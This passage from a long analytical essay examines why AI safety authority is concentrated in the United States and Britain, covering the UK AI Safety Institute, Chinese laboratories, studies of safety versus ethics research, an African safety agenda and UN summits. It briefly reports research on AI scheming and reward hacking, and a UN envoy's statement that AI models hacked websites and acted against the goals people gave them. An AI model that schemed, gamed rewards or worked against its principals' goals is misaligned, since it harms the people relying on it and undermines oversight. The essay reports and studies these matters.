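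The institute then had to recruit people who could use the access. Its London team had just over 30 members in May 2024, when the government announced an office in San Francisco. The government was itself acting on the proximity argument. Carter reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* that the official reasons included the Bay Area's technical talent and contact with the largest laboratories.

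Official status also helped with recruitment. On its website, UK AISI published a senior researcher's reasons for choosing it over a company. The researcher expected to have much more influence there than in a laboratory's safety team, because so few senior technical people worked close to policy. All but one of the people the researcher consulted agreed.

In November 2024 UK AISI released dozens of tests for language models that anyone could use. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with more than £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time UK AISI announced the first 60 grants. According to Manifund, its backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, so two companies whose models UK AISI tests also help pay for research that the institute selects.

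The report commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Britain funds the secretariat and houses it within its institute.

Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated an advisory panel for the first full edition, but the writers had the final say over the content. Most of the writers worked at American or British institutions such as Stanford, MIT and Oxford, but the two lead writers were at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and the KIRA Center in Berlin. One writer came from Concordia AI in Beijing, and the senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The report is therefore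 more international than the field's specialist organisations. Britain mainly acts as organiser and host, which gives its officials regular contact with experts and governments around the world.

The British case supports the view that access to models brings authority, but access need not come first, since Britain got much of it by offering money, official status and a summit. Defenders of the view can reply that another country could hardly have done the same without a laboratory like DeepMind and a pool of researchers nearby. Germany is some evidence for this, since it has similar research output but no comparable laboratory. But Germany also did not hold the first summit or set up a large testing institute in 2023, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having a major laboratory from the effect of government action.

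Britain's authority in AI safety has since attracted further resources. In October 2026 the American chip company Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. But Britain can still lose researchers to California. Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team left to start Resolution, which will have some researchers in London but its main base in Berkeley.

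### Chinese laboratories

Building frontier models is not enough to give a country's safety researchers much authority abroad. Chinese companies produce some of the world's most capable models, and other researchers often cite Chinese work on AI safety, but foreign governments seldom ask Chinese safety researchers for tests or advice.

Part of the explanation fits the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so researchers there lack even the ordinary access that an Anthropic fellow has. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. A student in Berkeley can study DeepSeek's published models as easily as a student in Beijing can, so being near DeepSeek is less of an advantage. Defenders of the argument can add that the best models have usually been American, and that those models most urgently need testing.

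Access cannot be the whole explanation. A British minister who received a warning from a Chinese laboratory's safety team would wonder whether the Chinese government had approved it, however good the team's access was. Language is another barrier, since work published only in Chinese reaches few foreign officials. Defenders of the view can best reply that authority needs both access and trust, and that the USA and Britain have built trust through long cooperation on security. This makes the argument more accurate, but it also means that authority depends partly on political alliances, so a Chinese team could do equally good research and still have little influence in London. The advisory roles of Yao and Zhang show that Chinese experts can be heard in an international forum that invites them.

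### Theory, policy and forecasting

Some AI safety work requires no access to a frontier model, such as trying to prove that a training method is safe, drafting a licensing rule, or estimating when a capability will arrive. If access were the main cause of the concentration, this work should be more widely spread than technical research that requires access.

Technical staff are somewhat more concentrated in the USA and the UK than non-technical staff. Among the specialist organisations on McAleese's list that have a clear main office, the two countries have 94% of the technical staff and 69% of the non-technical staff. Much of that difference comes from the European AI Office in Brussels. Without it, the two countries' share of non-technical staff would be 78%. Access to models may explain some of the difference, but it does not explain why the USA and the UK lead so clearly in work that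 doesn't require it.

Defenders of this view can also argue that people who want to influence American or British law have good reason to be near the lawmakers. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, trained 74 fellows in London and Washington in 2025. But being near lawmakers is also a reason to work in Brussels on European law or in Delhi on Indian law, so it explains local influence better than international authority.

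For theory, the best reply is that theorists will also need access to models if AI systems come to do most research. Resolution wants to use AI systems to do much of its mathematical and experimental work, which will take frontier models and enormous amounts of computing. It set out to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and hopes for at least ten times as much if the work succeeds. Theory groups that settled in the Bay Area years ago did not need this access.

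The order of events also weakens the argument. The Singularity Institute, an early centre of theoretical work on AI risk that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved to the Bay Area in February 2005 (Ruby, 2020, *The SF Bay Area*). The charity evaluator GiveWell, from which Coefficient Giving grew, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in 2013. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Defenders can answer that the early organisations came for Silicon Valley's engineers and donors, and that the laboratories later chose the area for the same reasons. That is plausible, but access to frontier models cannot explain who was already considered an expert on AI risk when OpenAI opened.

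## The view that a small founding community decided what counts as AI safety

When OpenAI opened in 2015, a small group in California and Oxford had already been writing about the dangers of very advanced AI for over a decade. According to the second view, this group decided what the field was about and whose judgement counted, and everyone who came later had to join on their terms. People who hold this view often also criticise the narrow sense of AI safety for leaving out harms that matter more to people outside the founding group.

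### The first institutions and texts

Most of the early institutions and texts came from the San Francisco Bay Area or Oxford.

| Year | Institution or text | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Atlanta, then the Bay Area from 2005 |
| 2003 | Nick Bostrom's paper with the paperclip thought experiment | Oxford |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford |
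| 2009 | LessWrong, a web forum | Online |
| 2009–2011 | Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, early effective altruist groups | Oxford |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Oxford |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Bay Area |
| 2018 | Alignment Forum | Online, run from Berkeley |

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern work on alignment (making AI systems follow human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught American writer who founded the Singularity Institute. Many prominent researchers say his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field.

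The Future of Humanity Institute gave similar ideas a base at the University of Oxford. Its founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a machine that is told to make paperclips and, without malice, destroys humanity to get more material. The institute also sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he started LessWrong, so the Californian and Oxford groups knew each other's work from the mid-2000s. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

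Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, began among philosophers at Oxford. It first focused on causes such as malaria nets. Some of its leaders then adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously, which gave them a reason to make preventing human extinction one of their top priorities.

Roytburg and Miller connect the field's technical vocabulary to these writers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well in a way its makers did not want), supervising work that is hard to check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. Roytburg and Miller link side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, and supervision to the difficulty of overseeing a superintelligence. These links are fairly loose, since the paper's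 main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, and an engineer anywhere can study the five problems without thinking about extinction. But its authors all worked in the Bay Area, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.

The worry is older than the founding community. Wang traces it to a 1960 essay by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. The founding community built institutions, a shared vocabulary and eventually full-time jobs around that worry. The community stayed small for a long time. As late as 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described AI safety as a nascent field with workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own.

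### How the community recruits and trains its members

The most detailed study of the community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said the project began in 2022 by asking what jobs 80,000 Hours advertised and who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

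Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, based on observing what the community does. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four practices that keep the community going: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so the study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. They also did not count who gains and who loses, so the effect of each practice on outsiders is partly inferred.

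Careers advice comes mainly from 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed's examples of employers on its job board are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government. A graduate in Lagos can read the advice for free but may well find that the jobs it recommends are abroad. The standard reading also comes from a small group. Ahmed mentions three books by Oxford philosophers: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

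Newer guides still direct people to the same places. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists seven research institutes for mathematicians who want to enter the field, and at least five of them are in Berkeley. The guide is also a good example of openness, since anyone can work on its list of unsolved problems from home.

The community recruits deliberately. *Building the field of AI safety*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main website, defines field-building as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". In the LessWrong post *now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, the writer jokes about a "pyramid scheme" argument in which recruiting "two other people like me" multiplies one's impact. If recruiters look for people like themselves, a field that began in Oxford and the Bay Area will keep recruiting people who already live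 there or can easily move there.

Anyone can join LessWrong, but membership of the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer. People can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong, while a job in alignment is not enough. A Korean professor of machine learning who wanted to join would therefore have to write in English, on an unfamiliar website, for the approval of people who may never have heard of her. Groups elsewhere can be nearly invisible to this audience. In *open thread 323*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the community, the announcement of a technical conference in Tokyo began with the joke "The Japanese AI safety community apparently exists", which relied on readers not knowing of any such community.

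Forecasts affect which risks seem urgent, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called forecasting a common feature of AI safety research. The people who choose the questions therefore have some influence over the field's priorities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) drew up a research agenda with the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Whoever sets up such a panel must first decide who counts as an expert. A tournament on Chinese AI chips by the forecasting website Metaculus, announced on the EA Forum, supported research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

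Good contacts also help a forecast reach the public. In *Open Thread 366*, Astral Codex Ten asked its readers for introductions to a major newspaper and a policy journal on behalf of a former OpenAI researcher with a large forecasting project. The project was almost certainly AI 2027, a scenario that received wide coverage in 2025. However, forecasting websites score predictions, so an unknown forecaster in Manila can build a record that people in Berkeley would find hard to dismiss.

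Much of the community's research appears first on its forums, without formal peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed several reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Such researchers lose little by skipping a conference. Someone in Hyderabad whose university rewards only peer-reviewed papers has good reason to publish at conferences instead, and may then miss the forum discussions that funders read.

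Prize competitions seem more open because a stranger can win one. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The fund was unusually willing to pay people for disagreeing with it, but it also chose the questions and stated them as probabilities, in a style that regular readers of the forums already knew. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange that November, before the contest closed.

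Together, these practices would favour people who read English easily, know the canon and have friends in the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* adds that heavy reliance on trust and reputation can lead to a monoculture whose members share the same blind spots. It proposes that researchers publish their data and other materials so that outsiders can check their claims.

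Ahmed also told Overthink that people in the community say that, if artificial general intelligence has bad outcomes, it would at least be better for it to come from the United States than from China. If that attitude is common, Chinese researchers will find it harder to be accepted as authorities. This is her impression, however, and the Chinese advisers to the International AI Safety Report are some evidence against it. She described most of her interviewees as very earnest and said not all of them identified as effective altruists.

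### Objections to the narrow definition

Other critics focus more on the community's definition of safety than on its habits. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. At the time, governments and companies were investing in AI safety, while some companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products.

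This is mainly an objection to the field's methods, and people in any country could make it. Seth Lazar works in Canberra, but Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the criticism came partly from people close to American policy.

Okolo (2025) presented a more geographic version of this view in *A new writing series*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She argued that the dominant discussion of AI safety follows a Western framework, mainly serves institutions in rich countries, and often favours abstract future scenarios over harms that people suffer now. Her article introduced commentaries by six contributors on Africa, Southeast Asia, Oceania, the Caribbean and Latin America. For example, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which runs seminars and fellowships for African safety researchers, was to examine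 how openly available models could help technical work in Africa. Ben Kereopa-Yorke planned to argue from an Indigenous point of view that the discussion in Oceania puts growth and control ahead of sustainability and sovereignty.

Okolo's own definition of the field includes both biased algorithms and existential risk, so her complaint is about which of them gets attention. She offers little measurement of that. Her best evidence is that widely used tests of language models, such as MMLU and SuperGLUE, rely heavily on English and on American knowledge. But these two tests measure general ability, so we can infer little from them about who defined safety. Okolo also points out that AI disproportionately harms Black, Indigenous and disabled people in rich countries. If she is right, the field's priorities may fail people there as well as in poorer countries.

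### How often safety papers mention harm to people

In November 2026, Mírian Silva, who works in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Serena Oduro, who works in New York, tried to measure what the narrow definition leaves out. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety overtook ethics in 2025.

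In 11% of the safety papers and 78% of the ethics papers, at least one sentence mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, and about 1% used studies of human participants.

Much of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from the study's definitions. Silva and Oduro define AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and AI safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classify each paper under only one of the two, according to its main focus. A paper mainly about an AI system that discriminates against job applicants therefore counts as ethics, even if its author considers discrimination a safety problem.

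The rule for counting harm widens the gap further. A paper that mentions only catastrophic risk, or only "harmful content" in general, does not count as mentioning harm to people. Suppose an abstract describes a way to stop a model from helping terrorists make a virus. Unless the abstract also mentions some other harm to people, the paper counts among the 89% of safety papers that mention none.

The result is very different under the broad definition of AI safety, which covers both groups. Of the 6,408 safety and ethics papers, 3,532 (55%) mention harm to people. The study shows that researchers in the narrow field seldom write about such harm in their abstracts, but it cannot show that they consider it unimportant.

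Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem. They chose the narrow definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards or stop. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for discrimination. The exceptions they found were the frameworks of Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere. They also offer three checks that they consider independent of their classes, but all three concern race and none tests the gap in harm to people.

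The number of safety papers that mention race still depends on which papers count as safety, but the other two checks depend less on that choice. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published just 2.5% of all the papers. Some of the 254 found that safety measures themselves caused harm. For example, filters for toxic language can treat African American English unfairly. Safety researchers have reason to care about faults in their own tools, so these findings are better evidence of a blind spot than the headline percentages.

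Researchers in the narrow field also publish little at these conferences about the catastrophes they warn of. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well, though some of that research may ultimately be meant to prevent catastrophe. The study also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where more of the work on catastrophic risk probably appears.

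None of these results compares countries, since Silva and Oduro did not record where the authors worked.

### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp has the same limitation, because their study measures separation between subjects, not between countries. They labelled authors by keyword, so a safety researcher in London who writes with a safety researcher in Delhi counts as staying within one camp, while two colleagues at Stanford can count as crossing between camps.

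The figure also covers only 4,564 of the 20,690 authors, because the rest had too few papers to be included. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation used only two groups, so it probably left out the 51% of authors who had used terms from both lists, or assigned each of them to a side.

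Within those limits, Roytburg and Miller found that the network was more divided than chance would produce, based on shuffling the labels at random many times. Links between the camps also depend heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

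Some separation between disciplines is normal. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc compares the figure with a study of all Brazilian science, in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within one discipline, but warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. bradleclerc attributes the divide between safety and ethics largely to separate funding. If so, that funding helps keep the founding community's boundary in place.

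The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. Agreement was much higher for ethics, at 81%. Anyone who uses both studies to describe "the AI safety community" is therefore describing two rather different groups of people.

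### What the community gained and lost by working apart

The founding community can reply that nobody else wanted to do the work. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. American public funders had little interest either. Without its own donors and forums, the community might have had to wait for universities to take its questions seriously, and alignment research might have started years later.

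Working apart from outsiders also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he could message someone he knew but had to vet a stranger. Such delays matter to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. But favoring acquaintances puts outsiders at a disadvantage, even though a stranger may be the better researcher.

Some members of the founding community say they deserve authority because they were right early. One EA Forum discussion is titled *the ai people have been right a lot*. A sceptical commenter replied that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made dangerous machines familiar to everyone. The commenter is right about the basic idea, but the films did not produce a research programme. A better objection is that being right about the importance of AI does not make someone right about which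 safeguards work.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, is fairly critical of the results, describing an intellectual bubble in which funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings and a few ideas can dominate. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, attributed its popularity to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods because they ignored the established conferences.

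Another example is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers compared this work with efforts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago, when scientists too readily saw what they hoped to see. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on scheming. These researchers took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

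Insularity can also weaken the community's political position. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement issued its warnings before it had built a broad coalition.

These are all reasons to check the community's claims more carefully, but they do not show that the claims are false. The same applies to a harsher charge that Silva and Oduro take from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas to early twentieth-century eugenics. Even if the history is correct, a warning about loss of control has to be judged on the evidence. The history is more relevant to the field's values, such as whose lives people have in mind when they speak of saving humanity.

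Defenders also argue that the narrow definition cannot neglect any region, because extinction would kill everyone. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, and it gives every region a reason to care about extinction, but it does not establish how likely extinction is or how much present harm people should tolerate to prevent it. If everyone would die, everyone also has a claim to take part in the decision, so the argument does not support leaving it to specialists in two countries.

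### What the founding community explains

Theorists gathered in the Bay Area and Oxford before there were frontier models to study, and the early community explains this better than money and access do. It also helps explain why so many people who work on policy are in Britain. GovAI, for example, began inside the Future of Humanity Institute.

This view also explains why a highly cited field can go almost unnoticed. Many Chinese and Indian researchers study whether AI systems are reliable or resist attack, which the broad definition includes. They have worked without the founding community's vocabulary, forums or friendships, and seldom appear on its lists. A shortage of money or computing power cannot be the whole reason for their absence, because Tsinghua has enough of both to lead the world in highly cited articles.

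The founders also had some influence on where the money and models are. Effective altruists took up AI risk early, and Transformer suggests that this is partly why donors close to the movement dominate the field's funding. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first large investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some of the same writings about doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Access to laboratories therefore comes partly from the community's early position, although Silicon Valley would surely have attracted AI companies without it.

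British influence fits this history less well. The Future of Humanity Institute had been in Oxford for 18 years before the British government gained much authority in AI safety in 2023, with the taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit.

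## The view that every region needs its own experts and a vote on the rules

People who hold the third view argue that AI affects every region, so every region should have its own experts and some power over the rules. The views based on access and on the founding community are attempts to explain how the USA and the UK came to lead, while this one is more about what should happen now.

They disagree about where that power should come from. Some are researchers who take catastrophic risk as seriously as anyone in Berkeley and want to work on it from Nairobi or Delhi. They accept that authority should be based on expertise and want more experts in their own regions. Others, mainly diplomats and heads of government, want authority to be based on representation. They argue that Barbados should have a say because AI affects Barbadians, even if nobody there could test a frontier model.

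### Countries that look like bystanders

Early work on preventing an AI catastrophe dealt mostly with the United States, China and Europe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan, all of the ILINA Program, argued that this was a mistake even for someone who cares only about catastrophe and not about fairness. They gave four reasons to think that India, Singapore, Brazil and some other countries could affect whether anyone builds a highly capable but misaligned AI system.

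1. **Computing power.** Some of the machines that could train such a system may be in these countries. India had built 18 government supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. A government can make developers report large training runs and pause them if the model shows dangerous abilities. It can also send inspectors.
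2. **Human feedback.** Companies improve their models by paying people to compare answers, then training the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Much of this work goes to countries with low wages, such as Kenya, where one contractor reportedly paid about $13 to $16 a day. Higher minimum wages and taxes would make the method more expensive and so might slow the development of very capable AI.
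3. **Fine-tuning.** When a company lets anyone download a model, a skilled team in Bengaluru or Singapore can train it further at low cost and may make it more dangerous. Governments could require a risk assessment and, in severe cases, official approval before release.
4. **International rules.** Poorer countries have changed global agreements before, on subjects such as climate and medicines, and could do so again.

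Abungu and colleagues conceded that American law would remain the main control on American companies, even when they train models abroad, and that rich companies might simply pay more for feedback. They also conceded that supervising fine-tuning takes efficient public agencies, which many of these countries lack, although India and Singapore run competent tax authorities.

The proposal on feedback could also backfire. Human feedback is one of the main ways to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a company that spent less on it might release a less safe model. Abungu and colleagues assumed that no company would want to release a badly misaligned one. The contractors could also move the work to a country with lower taxes.

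The point about fine-tuning has held up better, because many capable Chinese models can now be downloaded. But people can retrain those models as easily in Texas as in Bengaluru. Every government therefore has good reason to have some experts, but this is only weak evidence that the Global South has special influence.

The first three reasons also apply to only a few countries. In the 2023 ranking of national AI capacity that Abungu and colleagues used, Singapore came third, while South Africa was 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd and last. Singapore is also far richer than most countries that people place in the Global South. For most of Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, the case depends largely on influence over international rules.

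The historical examples are real, but they are awkward precedents for AI safety. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India insisted that rich countries take on stricter duties. Under the agreement, developed countries should lead with absolute cuts in emissions across their economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets. In 2001 South Africa and its allies persuaded the members of the World Trade Organization to confirm that governments could allow cheap copies of patented medicines. In both cases, poorer countries won looser obligations. That may be fair for emissions and medicines, but an exemption from limits on dangerous AI would put everyone at risk, including the country that obtained it.

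Abungu and colleagues saw the danger that governments may support weaker international rules and enforce their own laws less strictly if they come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development. They therefore wanted these countries included in the talks from the start and their officials trained on the risks. Whether the influence of such countries makes the world safer will depend heavily on who advises their governments, which is a strong reason to have local experts.

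### An African plan

Abungu and Adan were also among the 25 authors of a plan for a whole continent. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, proposed five measures:

1. AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to social and economic harm.
2. An African AI safety institute to test locally developed models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
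3. Public education about AI, from school lessons to training for officials.
4. An early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with test sets in more than 25 African languages.
5. A yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years, to report on incidents, draft model laws and bargain jointly with technology companies.

To show the need, they used a global index of responsible AI. Of the 41 African countries it covered, only 11 (26.8%) had any recorded activity, by government or anyone else, on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Little was needed to count as activity, since part of Kenya's evidence was a government plan that called for a future AI strategy. But the index covers only November 2021 to November 2023, so it misses later work such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy. Kenya was the only African member of the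 international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own.

Segun and colleagues use the term "AI safety" broadly, and their list of risks includes job losses in call centres, electronic waste, police surveillance and online abuse of women. One of their headings mentions loss of control, but the text under it covers armed drones, mercenaries and militant groups, not AI systems that escape their makers. An institute built on this plan would therefore have authority over a wider range of subjects than most of the specialist organisations in Berkeley and London.

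Someone who uses the narrow sense of "AI safety" may consider much of the plan good policy but not AI safety. People who work on AI safety in Nigeria often meet this reaction. One answer is that a catastrophe could come gradually rather than through a sudden takeover, as officials and companies hand important decisions to AI systems until nobody is properly supervising them. This would be easier to miss where regulators are weak. Africa has about 1.4 billion people, and many of its governments have few technical staff. Local expertise is therefore relevant to the narrow field too, though there is still little evidence on how likely this gradual loss of control is.

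The plan is less independent of Britain than its title suggests. Abungu was at Cambridge, and Adan and another co-author were at Oxford. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that Africans living abroad, universities and campaign groups do much of the continent's work on AI safety. These people know the region well, but an African government that wants their advice may have to seek it from England.

### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

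Supporters of representation by states look first to the United Nations. In August 2025 its General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in remarks published by the United Nations that the panel provides evidence and the Dialogue must provide direction.

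The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposes a list based on expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. The General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

Under this rule, Americans and Britons can hold at most four of the 40 seats, or 10%, although their countries have 72% of the staff at specialist safety organisations. The members must come from at least 20 countries. But the limit applies to nationality, not to where people work. A Kenyan at Stanford would count as Kenyan, so the panel could still lean towards American universities.

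In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In a preliminary report published in July, the panel warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses, damage to societies and the environment, and difficulty in controlling the technology, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The panel therefore covers both the narrow and broad senses of AI safety.

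The Global Dialogue met for the first time that same month in Geneva. A UN summary of the closing session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, describes the Dialogue's mandate as to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions on AI governance. The Dialogue cannot make rules. Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities, and one session dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

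The Dialogue's clearest achievement was attendance. According to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news service report carried by allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He cannot have meant this literally, because 86 countries had signed a declaration on AI at a summit in New Delhi five months earlier, and 111 and 86 add up to more than the UN's 193 members. Still, many governments had clearly had little part in earlier talks.

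### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, a podcast interview with Goldberg, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained why the summit was held. AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them, and 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Gill added that risks also arise far from the frontier laboratories, wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions.

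Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that, at the close of the summit, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. The UN's news service also quotes a milder request, to "begin discussions" on such a framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. It would not be a treaty, so a government could meet every deadline and still have no rules to enforce until it changed its own law.

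Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that the summit's declaration set a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges but named no donors. The target is larger than the roughly $1.9 billion that the 13 philanthropic funders in Manifund's estimate expected to give in 2026. For now the UN has a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026), the United Arab Emirates' news agency.

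Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave the clearest argument for representation. Asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them. A country can suffer such an attack even if it has no AI companies, and poor countries are badly prepared for one. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

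Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company might prefer to lose the sale. Mottley's demand would be more effective if many small states made it together. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, made a similar suggestion in a video message to the summit. He wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate declaration, before they could sell in a market. That threat would work much better for the European Union than for the Caribbean countries.

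### American and Chinese support

No framework for frontier AI would achieve much without the United States and China. Before the summit, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reported that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts would probably attend. Afterwards, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had promised anything. It also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan pointed out that neither country had supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Gill helped to organise the summit, so he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

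In September 2025, the American government rejected calls for a legally binding global body to oversee AI and preferred voluntary frameworks, according to Fast Company (2025). A year later, President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. But The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported that the text contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI and that critics thought it too general to protect the public. A call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models drew support from 32 states and the European Commission. So far, governments seem unable to get a very large group of signatories to agree to a demanding text.

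### BRICS and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has its own proposal for sharing authority more widely. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in that city. The Chinese government said it would coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI.

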